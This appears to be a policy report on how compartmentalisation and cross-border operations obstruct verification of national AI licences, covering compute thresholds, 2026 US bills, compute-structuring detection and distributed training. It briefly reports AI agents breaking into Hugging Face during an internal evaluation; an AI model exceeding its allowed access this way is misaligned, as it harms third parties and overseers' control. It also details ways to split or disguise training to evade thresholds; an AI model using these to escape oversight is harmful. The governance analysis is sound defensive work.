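# Compartmentalisation and Cross-Border Operations as Obstacles to Verifying National AI Licences

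## What would a national AI licence require a regulator to check?

A national licence for artificial intelligence (AI) is permission that a developer must get from one country's regulator before it may train, use or release certain AI models. Governments have long licensed banks and nuclear plants this way, and since 2023 legislators, campaigners and a few AI companies have proposed licensing the most capable models. Some licence conditions would apply to the finished model, such as a safety test it must pass. Others would be development limits, which restrict how a company may develop AI, for example by capping the computing power used to build a model or banning a type of research.

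The regulator must then check whether developers keep to the licence's conditions. A developer may divide its work so that few people see all of it, or spread the work over several countries. How much either practice obstructs these checks depends on what the licence covers, which many proposals define by a measure of computing power.

### Compute, training runs and thresholds

Compute means either the computing hardware used for AI or the amount of calculation done on it. Engineers measure the amount in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. They measure the speed of chips and data centres in FLOP/s, or operations per second.

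An AI model consists mostly of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. To train a language model, the computer repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, until the data or the budget runs out. By a common rule of thumb, this takes six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of a word). A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). On 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run lasts about 35 days. Developers often train the finished model further, for instance to follow instructions, and these runs add to the total.

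A compute threshold makes such a total the trigger for a legal duty. Its main advantage is that a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, whereas nobody knows what the model can do until it exists. But the total is only a proxy for danger, and somebody has to decide what to include in it. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the count includes the original training run and any substantial modification afterwards. The total for the model in the example is about an eighth of that threshold. The bill also has higher tiers for developers that spend heavily on AI, and it counts affiliates' spending too, so a company could not drop a tier just by moving its budget to a sister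 firm.

Another House bill, Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, sets its thresholds in dollars. It applies when training a system takes more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A regulator would use records of chips and hours to check the FRONTIER threshold, and would check Lieu's with invoices and sales records, though a system has sales only after a company puts it on the market.

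### How a licence differs from reports and audits

The AI safety laws that American states have passed so far mostly do not require developers to obtain a licence. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026), California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report any critical incident since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. A developer with a reporting duty goes ahead and informs the state, while an audit duty requires an outsider to compare the developer's conduct with a standard, usually after the fact. Neither duty requires the developer to wait for approval, and nor do voluntary audits, such as those six technology executives agreed to in a White House accord of September 2026, described in AP's *Beyond Nvidia,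 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Under a licensing system, a developer may not start a project until the regulator approves it. The regulator must assess the project in advance, check that the developer then does what the application described, and look for people doing the licensed activity without having applied. Some developers also fail to comply with reporting laws, but the incentive to evade licensing is stronger because an unlicensed project avoids the wait for approval that its licensed rivals face.

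According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful frontier models, those with the most advanced capabilities, in 2023. Regulators and legislators then moved towards safety frameworks that the companies write and publish themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Members of Congress then introduced a series of bills, some of which revive the idea of prior permission.

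These proposals differ in what they would license. The July FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce license the independent organisations that assess AI companies, but would not require developers to hold a licence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework not yet introduced as a bill, would license the company itself on the model of a national bank. A company worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would need separate approval before release, and executives would have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty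 of perjury. The framework does not define "AI company" or settle how its restrictions apply to particular corporate structures, which is a large gap for companies with many subsidiaries.

### Permission to release and permission to develop

A release licence applies when a model reaches customers or the public. Enforcement is comparatively easy because anyone can see that a new model is on sale, and the regulator only has to ask for the licence. A developer could still lie about how it made the model or what the tests found.

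A development licence covers earlier work: training, experiments, and the use of a model inside the company that built it. Some of that work never leads to a product. A company may train a model only to generate data for another model, or keep its best system for its own researchers. In these cases, there is no launch to prompt the regulator to check.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much can happen before a developer releases a model. The breach began during an internal OpenAI evaluation with an unreleased model. Lieu introduced his kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill covers systems that an operator offers to third parties and, as Broadband Breakfast points out, excludes incidents within structured testing, so it seems not to cover the incident that prompted it.

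Other proposals would regulate development directly. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. California's governor has recommended giving the state authority to cap the computing power a company may use for AI research done by AI systems. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, calls the package much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose. So far it is only advice to a legislature that returns on 7 December.

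To enforce that cap, a regulator would have to know what the company's chips were doing, including chips that serve no customer, and sort the hours into AI research by AI systems and everything else. Because the cap limits a total, missing one cluster of chips would make the regulator's total wrong even if its figures for all the others were accurate.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a campaign group, called for tiered licensing in *A Narrow Path*, its 2024 plan for keeping AI under human control. Its brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out a single American scheme that covers both development and release.

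- A **training licence** applies to developers who want to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The applicant submits detailed plans for managing the risks of development and deployment, with procedures for shutting down a system whose risks prove unacceptable.
- A **compute licence** applies to cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. They must track their hardware and verify who their customers are, as banks do under "know your customer" rules.
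- An **application licence** applies to developers who build on a licensed model. They declare the purposes and sectors of use, and a modification that makes the model more capable comes back to the regulator. Applications that closely resemble an existing licence, without a significant gain in capability, receive automatic approval.

One of the two numbers measures computing speed and the other measures total operations. A data centre running at exactly 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the compute licence would cover sites far too small to train a licensable model on their own in a reasonable time. Roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips reach 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at their peak speed in a number format common for training. Because installations that small would need a licence, the regulator would have a great many licensees to supervise,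 but it would also hold a register of hardware that does not depend on what model developers choose to report. Even if a company never applies for a training licence, its cloud provider still has to know that it is a customer.

ControlAI would give these powers to an independent agency, built from the US AI Safety Institute and run by commissioners from both parties. Fees from the regulated companies could pay for it. A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of dangerous models or applications.

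The agency would also enforce outright prohibitions, which ControlAI wants to apply even to models below the compute thresholds. They include bans on systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and on AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. The second ban would severely disrupt current practice, since AP reports that frontier models already write their own internal code. It would also be the hardest part of the scheme to check, because a developer below 10²⁵ FLOP has no reason to file a training application. The regulator would therefore have to look for prohibited research among projects that nobody had to declare.

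### The American bills of December 2026

Four bills before Congress or in public draft come closest to a national licence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the draft SAFE AI Act from Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The fourth, the Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), goes much further, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

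| Bill | What needs permission | Who decides | Access to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations test models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | No general licence, but models must meet federal safety standards | Commerce Secretary, who can block a release | Government evaluators work inside the company and test before internal or external deployment |
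| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No general licence and no binding federal safety standards | Government, which can block dangerous models | Independent verification organisations test models |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Work on "advanced" AI | Secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Complete access to digital and physical infrastructure, data centres included |

Only the MONITOR Act is a release licence in the strict sense. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, the date on his press release at Targeted News Service. In September, he had already praised the idea of independent monitors within AI companies who would evaluate and report risks, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). A regulator under this bill can wait for developers to come forward, because any developer that wants to sell must do so.

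The SAFE AI Act reverses the default, so that a model may go ahead if it meets the standards and the Commerce Secretary does not object. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office presented the plan on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the sponsors released draft text on 2 December. The plan includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three they compare, and it is also the most demanding to verify. Its tests come before internal deployment, so they concern models that the public may never see. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, make companies adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight,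 which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. These are limits on development, and the one on inputs is again a limit on a sum. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months.

The July version of Trahan's bill would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reported. It would also have barred states from adding certain duties. Her 19 November revision preserves state laws that are more protective, and Hashim and colleagues find that none of their three bills would displace stronger state rules. The July bill's Republican co-lead, Rep. Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version. Unlike a licence, a power to block development works only if the government first learns of the dangerous model.

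Reps. Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed the Ban Superintelligence Act. When Sanders and Casar announced the plan in September, their summary defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that is capable enough to dominate humans. The act would permanently ban developing or deploying such a system. Laboratories would need a permit for less capable "advanced" AI, and the secretary could change the permit threshold as the technology changed. Wilkins mentions prison terms of up to 20 years for the worst offenders and ten-year bans from the industry for individual employees. Because the threshold can change, a project that needs no permit this year may need one next year. The department can only catch that project if it knew about it while it was exempt, or has a way to find out about it.

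As of early December 2026, none of the four is law. Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lau and colleagues write that it is still unclear what form any AI legislation would take. President Trump has resisted measures that might hold the industry back, and he can veto a bill.

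### The argument that a licence already exists

Some observers think the United States has a licensing system anyway. The Center for American Progress argues this from a sequence of events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order directing officials to write a voluntary framework for frontier models. One clause stated that nothing in its section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the public market. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The broad launch followed the administration's go-ahead, which Axios reported on 8 July. By early August officials had reportedly finished the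 framework and declined to publish it.

The think tank, a sharp critic of the administration, concedes that no single one of these steps amounts to licensing, but claims that together they do, because every developer has seen what may happen to a company that does not cooperate. The OpenAI episode is the best evidence, since the company itself described the request and held back its launch. This reading is not limited to the president's opponents. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The executive order does not refute the argument, because its clause withholds one source of authority for a licence and the Commerce Department acted under a different one, export control law.

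If this is a licence, it covers only a model's release. It gives the government leverage over companies that want to sell a model openly and fear losing the market, but a developer that trained a model and kept it for internal use would have no launch to delay. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell what a developer must show to get approval, or whether anyone checks it.

### Correct and complete declarations

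Every scheme described so far relies on declarations, which are developers' own statements of their sites, hardware and projects. Inspectors of nuclear materials check separately whether a declaration is correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it omits nothing it should include.

Suppose a company is legally required to declare 40 projects and declares 39. An auditor who picks 10 of the 39 at random has about a 26 per cent chance of picking any particular one, so a false statement about a single project will probably go unnoticed. Checking all 39 would put every false statement in front of someone who might notice it. But the fortieth project has no chance of being selected, however many of the declared projects the auditor checks, and the company may well receive a clean report in which every statement is true.

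To find the missing project, the auditor needs a lead from outside the list, such as an employee who talks or chips whose running hours the 39 declared projects don't account for. An auditor checking a release licence gets such a lead when the product goes on sale, but one checking a development licence does not. Compartmentalisation and cross-border operations, both ordinary features of AI companies, become obstacles when verifying a development licence.

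Compartmentalisation means dividing work so that each person or unit knows only the part it needs. Companies do it to protect trade secrets and to limit what a spy or a disgruntled employee could take. As a result, few people, perhaps nobody outside top management, could write out the full list of 40. A manager may sign an incomplete declaration in good faith, and the employees an auditor interviews may all answer honestly without mentioning a project they have never heard of.

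Internationalisation means spreading a developer's staff, companies, hardware or models over several legal jurisdictions. Developers usually do this for commercial reasons, such as to get cheap electricity or to hire engineers who don't want to move. A regulator may know that a foreign subsidiary runs a large data centre but have no legal right to enter the building or demand the logs.

Writers on AI governance mostly discuss compartmentalisation as secrecy or covert projects and cross-border operations as regulatory arbitrage, and seldom treat the two together. A single company can easily combine them. For example, a team at a foreign subsidiary might run a project on chips that the subsidiary rents in a third country, while headquarters staff know the team only by a code name.

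## Can a training run be split so that no part appears to need a licence?

A developer can divide a large training run so that every part stays below a compute threshold. Whether this hides the run depends on who adds the parts together. The threshold applies to total compute, but the records needed to calculate that total are in separate places, such as one data centre's logs, one cloud provider's invoices or one subsidiary's accounts.

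Banks must report transactions above a certain size, so some customers break a large payment into several small ones, which is called structuring. The equivalent in AI is compute structuring, and *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three forms of it. A developer can run the parts of the training one after another, passing along the partly trained model each time. It can also run them at the same time in different places, with each place training a copy of the model on its own share of the data and the copies regularly exchanging what they have learned. Or it can disguise training as other work, such as answering users' questions or simulating the weather.

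Many developers split training runs for innocent reasons, so a split run is not in itself a sign of evasion. The largest runs need well over 100 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to get in one place. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5.

### An illustrative run at four sites

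Suppose, for illustration, that a licence is required for training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the threshold would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, so about 29,000 chips could finish it in 100 days. If the developer divides the work equally over four sites, each site needs about 7,200 chips and reports 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold.

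A regulator that adds up all four sites sees the full run. If two of the sites are abroad and the regulator sees only the two domestic ones, it correctly counts 5 × 10²⁵ for those two but misses the rest of the run, so it has no reason to object.

Compartmentalisation can cause the same mistake when all four sites are in one country. Each site manager knows how many chips the site used and for how long, and can truthfully report a job of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The small team that combines the results may be the only people who know that the four jobs form a single training run. If each site files its own declaration, the regulator receives four truthful declarations of runs that appear to need no licence.

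This split would not avoid every rule. Each site would still perform more than the 10²⁵ operations at which ControlAI would require a training licence, so the developer would need more than ten sites to stay below that threshold. Each site would also run at about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, almost 30 times the level at which ControlAI would license a data centre. Even if the developer did not declare the training run, the regulator would know of four large installations and could ask what they had been used for during those 100 days.

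### Which computations count together

If the rule counted each company separately, the developer could avoid needing a licence by putting the four sites into four subsidiaries. The rule therefore has to add up the compute of all companies under common control, as the FRONTIER Act does for spending, and include contractors working on the developer's behalf.

A rule that aggregates computation by common control must also aggregate it by resulting model, which means adding up every computation that went into the final parameters, whoever performed it. Under common control alone, a large company could pass 10²⁶ operations by training hundreds of small, unrelated models, none of them powerful. The rule could also miss a training run that no company controls. Kryś and colleagues use "distributed training" for runs that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised training"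 for runs to which a community contributes hardware without a central coordinator. Nobody had achieved the fully decentralised version by mid-2025, though several start-ups were working on it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address many of these cases. They interpret the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may pose systemic risk. The Act requires providers of such models to notify the Commission and manage the risks. It does not require a licence, but a licence with a compute threshold would raise the same questions about which computation to count.

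Under the guidelines, which are not legally binding, a model's lifecycle begins with its first large training run. Any later development by the provider, or by others on its behalf, belongs to the same model, so a provider cannot restart the compute count by training in stages. If it merges the parameters of several models, the compute used to train all of them counts. The compute used to generate private training data with another model also counts, even if the provider discards the data. The provider's estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 per cent, in its own best judgement. A provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith may therefore have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

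In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission's guidelines do not count the compute that trained the teacher towards the student's total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that distillation and similar ways of reusing models can cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold. A developer could train a teacher with 10²⁶ operations in one country, keep it for internal use, and distil a comparable student in another country with about 10²⁵. An auditor who examined only the student would miss most of the compute behind it.

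*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would close this gap by counting everything the developer spends upstream of the final system, including on teacher models. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an even broader definition, which counts every computation that could have affected the model, traced back until a point where a human significantly changed the input.

The Commission's narrower count has practical advantages. A small company that distils somebody else's model often cannot find out how much compute was used to train the teacher model. Counting only the compute that the same developer used avoids this difficulty, but the regulator then has to establish which companies belong to that developer. A broad count also requires an auditor to connect more of the company's records, and in a compartmentalised company, the team that trained the student model may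 not know where the teacher came from.

### Detecting compute structuring

Seferis and Fist think cloud providers could recognise split runs using data they mostly already hold. Their proposal builds on *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes that cloud providers keep records for the regulator and do some of the verification.

Providers know what hardware a customer ordered and for how long. They also measure energy use, traffic between machines, and data entering and leaving the cluster, and some record how busy each chip is. They do not look at the customer's code or data. The proposal assumes that providers verify their customers' identities and report large workloads to each other or to a central regulator, which they so far do only in part. It also assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that a developer wants its model within about 18 months.

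The method has two steps. The provider first sorts each workload into a category:

- If the customer declares that the workload is training, it counts as training.
- Otherwise the provider compares three measurements with set limits: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A workload that reaches all three limits counts as training, and one that reaches only some of them as "potentially training".
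- A workload below all three limits counts as non-training.

Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations at this stage when the legal threshold is 10²⁶, so that fairly small pieces of a large run still show up.

A second algorithm then examines all of one customer's flagged workloads over every possible period. It adds up the workloads that ran one after another, adds up those that ran in parallel and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then combines the two groups. If any of these sums reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed is too high, the customer goes on a list for inspection. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a frontier run under it would take three to four years, by which time the model would be out of date. In the four-site example, this limit would be around 10¹⁸ operations a second. Each site runs at almost three times that speed,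 so a cloud provider would flag each one even without knowing about the others.

Seferis and Fist conclude that the method catches every form of structuring except parallel workloads that barely communicate. Running the parts in sequence does not help the developer, because the algorithm adds them up. After every training step, parallel copies normally exchange about as much data as the whole model contains, and they argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a large and regular flow. A customer can disguise a workload by adding fake activity but cannot remove the operations that training needs, so the disguise never lowers the measurements.

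These arguments are untested. Seferis and Fist did not run the algorithms on real workloads, and the public datasets of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training. They also accept false alarms in order to miss nothing, because they think few companies can afford frontier training. But AI companies now also use enormous amounts of compute to serve their users, and much of that work would reach at least one of the limits. Inspectors would still have to find out which flagged jobs were training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) warns that the defence fails if customers can disguise training so well that the host does not recognise it.

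Electricity use might help to distinguish training from other computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the rhythm of repeated training steps in a facility's power consumption. In simulations, their method recognised at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. The method is still unproven on a real data centre, and it is designed to detect training in which the chips work in step.

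A more basic weakness is that the second algorithm starts from a single customer's identity. If the four sites belong to four subsidiaries that rent under their own names, the provider sees four customers, each using 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore advises verifiers to assume that all of a cloud provider's customers may be working for one actor.

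*Governing Through the Cloud* says that a split within one provider is relatively easy to detect. A split across several is much harder to detect because no single provider has all the data, although in practice a customer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold the paper considers. Seferis and Fist expect the main difficulty in sharing these data to be political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report on it.

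Seferis and Fist also name trends that could undermine the method. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so the thresholds need regular revision. Published models are another problem, because anyone can remove their safety training with little compute. The greatest threat to the method itself is training in which the sites hardly need to communicate, especially if each site can be small.

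### Distributed training during an AI pause

Research on such training has moved quickly. The decentralised experiments that Seferis and Fist discuss produced models of at most a billion parameters, on four servers with eight chips each. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that by spring 2026 the largest published run of this type had produced Covenant-72B, a 72.7-billion-parameter model, using 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is still only about 1/200 of 10²⁶.

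These runs use DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a family of methods in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then exchange a compressed summary of how their copies have changed, average the changes and continue from the result. Kryś and colleagues report that these methods often cut communication by a factor of up to 500. In one run across the open internet, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

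Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Rahman built a simulator to find out whether a developer could break the ban in about two years using only clusters, or nodes, that are too small to register and communicate over ordinary internet connections. The table shows some of the cheapest configurations that the simulator found.

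| Operations that count towards the limit | Nodes | Hardware cost | Operations a single cluster would need for equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | about 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

A developer could thus pass the treaty's limit with two small clusters, and the EU's threshold with 34. But a model trained this way with 10²⁶ operations would be only about as good as one that a single cluster could train with 2.1 × 10²⁵. Small clusters have little memory, which keeps the model small, and a small model gains less and less from further training. Rahman considers this downward adjustment too large for models with moderate amounts of extra training, because developers often choose such models to save compute in later use.

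The larger figures are also less certain. Rahman calibrated the simulator on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. Rahman thinks the finding that distributed training can pass existing and proposed thresholds is robust, but that the exact numbers above 10²⁶ are not.

Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic as ineffective, the opposite of Seferis and Fist's conclusion. A node needs less than 40 megabits per second, well below the average download speed of an American household. They disagree partly because they consider different situations. A cloud provider already knows which of its customers run large AI workloads, but an authority looking for Rahman's nodes would have to pick them out among millions of internet connections.

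It is less clear how many people would have to keep the secret. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an April summary of the research, describes technicians visiting each of "tens of thousands of nodes" and concludes that some of the technicians would talk. Rahman's full paper, published in May, has far fewer nodes, as the table shows. It argues that the workforce grows with the number of locations, but neither document estimates the number of technicians. A leak seems likely with several thousand locations, but a handful of trusted people could probably look after 34 locations, and a technician who installs one machine would not have to know that it belongs to a network.

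Rahman ranks chip tracking, whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work on purchases and finances highest. Hardware worth $3.8 billion is hard to buy unnoticed, though a $1.6 million purchase would hardly stand out. Rahman also recommends changing the registration rule. The draft treaty defined a cluster's size by its speed alone, so a developer could fill a small node with chips that have unusually large memories and train a bigger model on it. Adding a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100 chips, would require about five times as many nodes for a model of the same quality. At that ratio, the 34 nodes would become roughly 170. The change would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ run by about 50 per cent, according to the paper, but it "nearly doubles" the cost of a frontier-scale run, according to the April summary. A determined developer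 could afford either increase, so the main effect of the limit would be to create more sites that could be discovered.

### What a training threshold misses

Even a regulator that counted every operation correctly could miss a dangerous model, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the lowest rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Any one of the four sites in the example could then train an equivalent model in about 44 days without splitting the run. At the highest rate, the capability would take fewer than 2 × 10²⁴ operations within a year.

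Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold, and the European Commission has the power to adjust the EU's. But a lower threshold covers more developers and smaller clusters. *The Closing Window* concludes that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were eventually enough to train a dangerous model.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the EU use the training compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. This works for a law that asks the leading companies to assess their risks. It works less well for a licence meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of everyone's hands, because a model can fall out of the top 20 without becoming any safer.

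Developers can also make a model more capable after the main training run. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A regulator that looked only at the new run would hardly notice it, which is another reason to count the compute used to train the original model.

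A count of training compute, however broad, leaves out the compute a developer uses to run the model. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or attempt a problem many times so that the developer can pick the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses a lot of compute to answer. None of the threshold regimes it compares attaches any obligation to that compute. The work is also easier to divide than training, because separate attempts at a problem can run in different countries without exchanging any data until someone compares the answers. To a cloud provider, these attempts may look just like serving customers.

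## What can an auditor miss inside a compartmentalised company?

Chip counts and electricity readings show how much computing a company did, but not what the work was for. To find that out, a regulator has to send someone to read documents and question staff. But AI companies deliberately limit what each employee can see, usually for good reasons.

### Why AI companies divide their work

A trained model's parameters, also called its weights, are data, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training run. Research methods are even easier to steal, since a rival may need only one overheard sentence to learn which of ten approaches worked. Customers also send AI companies contracts and private questions that most employees have no reason to read.

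OpenAI is the best-documented case. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to the company, reported stricter controls on sensitive information and tougher vetting of staff. The changes accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Under a practice called "information tenting", employees can access only the projects they are cleared for. The Decoder gives the example of the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, which its developers could discuss only with colleagues who also had access. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the restrictions apply even to senior staff.

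These articles all relay the same newspaper report, but Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, supports it from his own experience. According to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos*, he described information split between separate workspaces on Slack, a messaging service, with layers of permissions. Other developers have the same kinds of secrets to protect, though less is public about how they do it.

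A licence would probably increase compartmentalisation. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list the measures needed to protect a highly capable internal model, including development environments cut off from the internet, limits on who may interact with the model and monitoring for insider threats. A regulator that requires such measures is also requiring the company to withhold information about the model from most of its staff.

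### How compartments weaken an audit

Take again the company that declares 39 of its 40 projects. Suppose it has 3,000 employees, 30 of whom know about the undeclared project.

The audit begins with an agreement on which sites, dates, systems and questions it will cover. If the company hires the auditor, management has a large say in this agreement and works from its own list of projects. The auditor's conclusion holds only for what the agreement covers.

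Interviews can also miss the undeclared project. If the auditor picks 20 employees at random from the whole company, the chance of meeting at least one of the 30 people on the project is about 18 per cent. If the auditor interviews only people whom management has put forward for the 39 declared projects, the chance may be close to zero. Twenty honest denials are weak evidence that no such project exists, because even with random selection the auditor would hear them about 82 per cent of the time when it does.

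The documents have the same weakness. Each project may keep its own chat workspace, code repository and files, and the auditor's account opens only those the company has named. If the auditor searches for a project the company hasn't named, the result looks the same as a search of the whole company that found nothing. If an invoice uses a code name, the auditor also can't tell whether it paid for a training run or office furniture.

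Someone has to confirm that the company's list of projects is complete, and no project leader can. A few departments, however, work across the compartments. The finance department sees the spending, the security office knows who has clearance for what, and the team that allocates chips sees how many hours they are used. An auditor who is allowed to combine these records has a real chance of noticing a gap in the list, but only if the audit's scope includes those departments.

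### Concealment and ignorance

Management may deliberately leave a project off the list because it knows the project needs a licence. Or nobody at the top may know enough to write a complete list. Kwon and Casper describe how easily this could happen with models that a company uses only internally. Teams keep training them on company data, connect them to new tools and copy one model into several variants that then develop separately. An honest inventory from January may therefore be wrong by March.

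After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let in outside investigators led by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI was still investigating at the time, and its understanding of what had happened on its own systems kept changing.

Concealment and ignorance need different rules. The perjury penalty in Rep. Jayapal's charter plan should deter an executive from hiding a project, but an executive who has never heard of the project commits no perjury by leaving it out. The penalty therefore also gives executives a reason not to ask what projects exist. To deal with ignorance, a licence would have to require a central register of projects and models, and penalise a company for failing to keep one. The register would also make concealment riskier, because management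 could no longer easily pass off a missing project as an oversight.

### Internal models in the laws of 2025

Kwon and Casper examined how four frontier AI frameworks from 2025 treat models that a company uses only internally. The frameworks were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a bill in the US Senate. They found three gaps, which would also affect a development licence.

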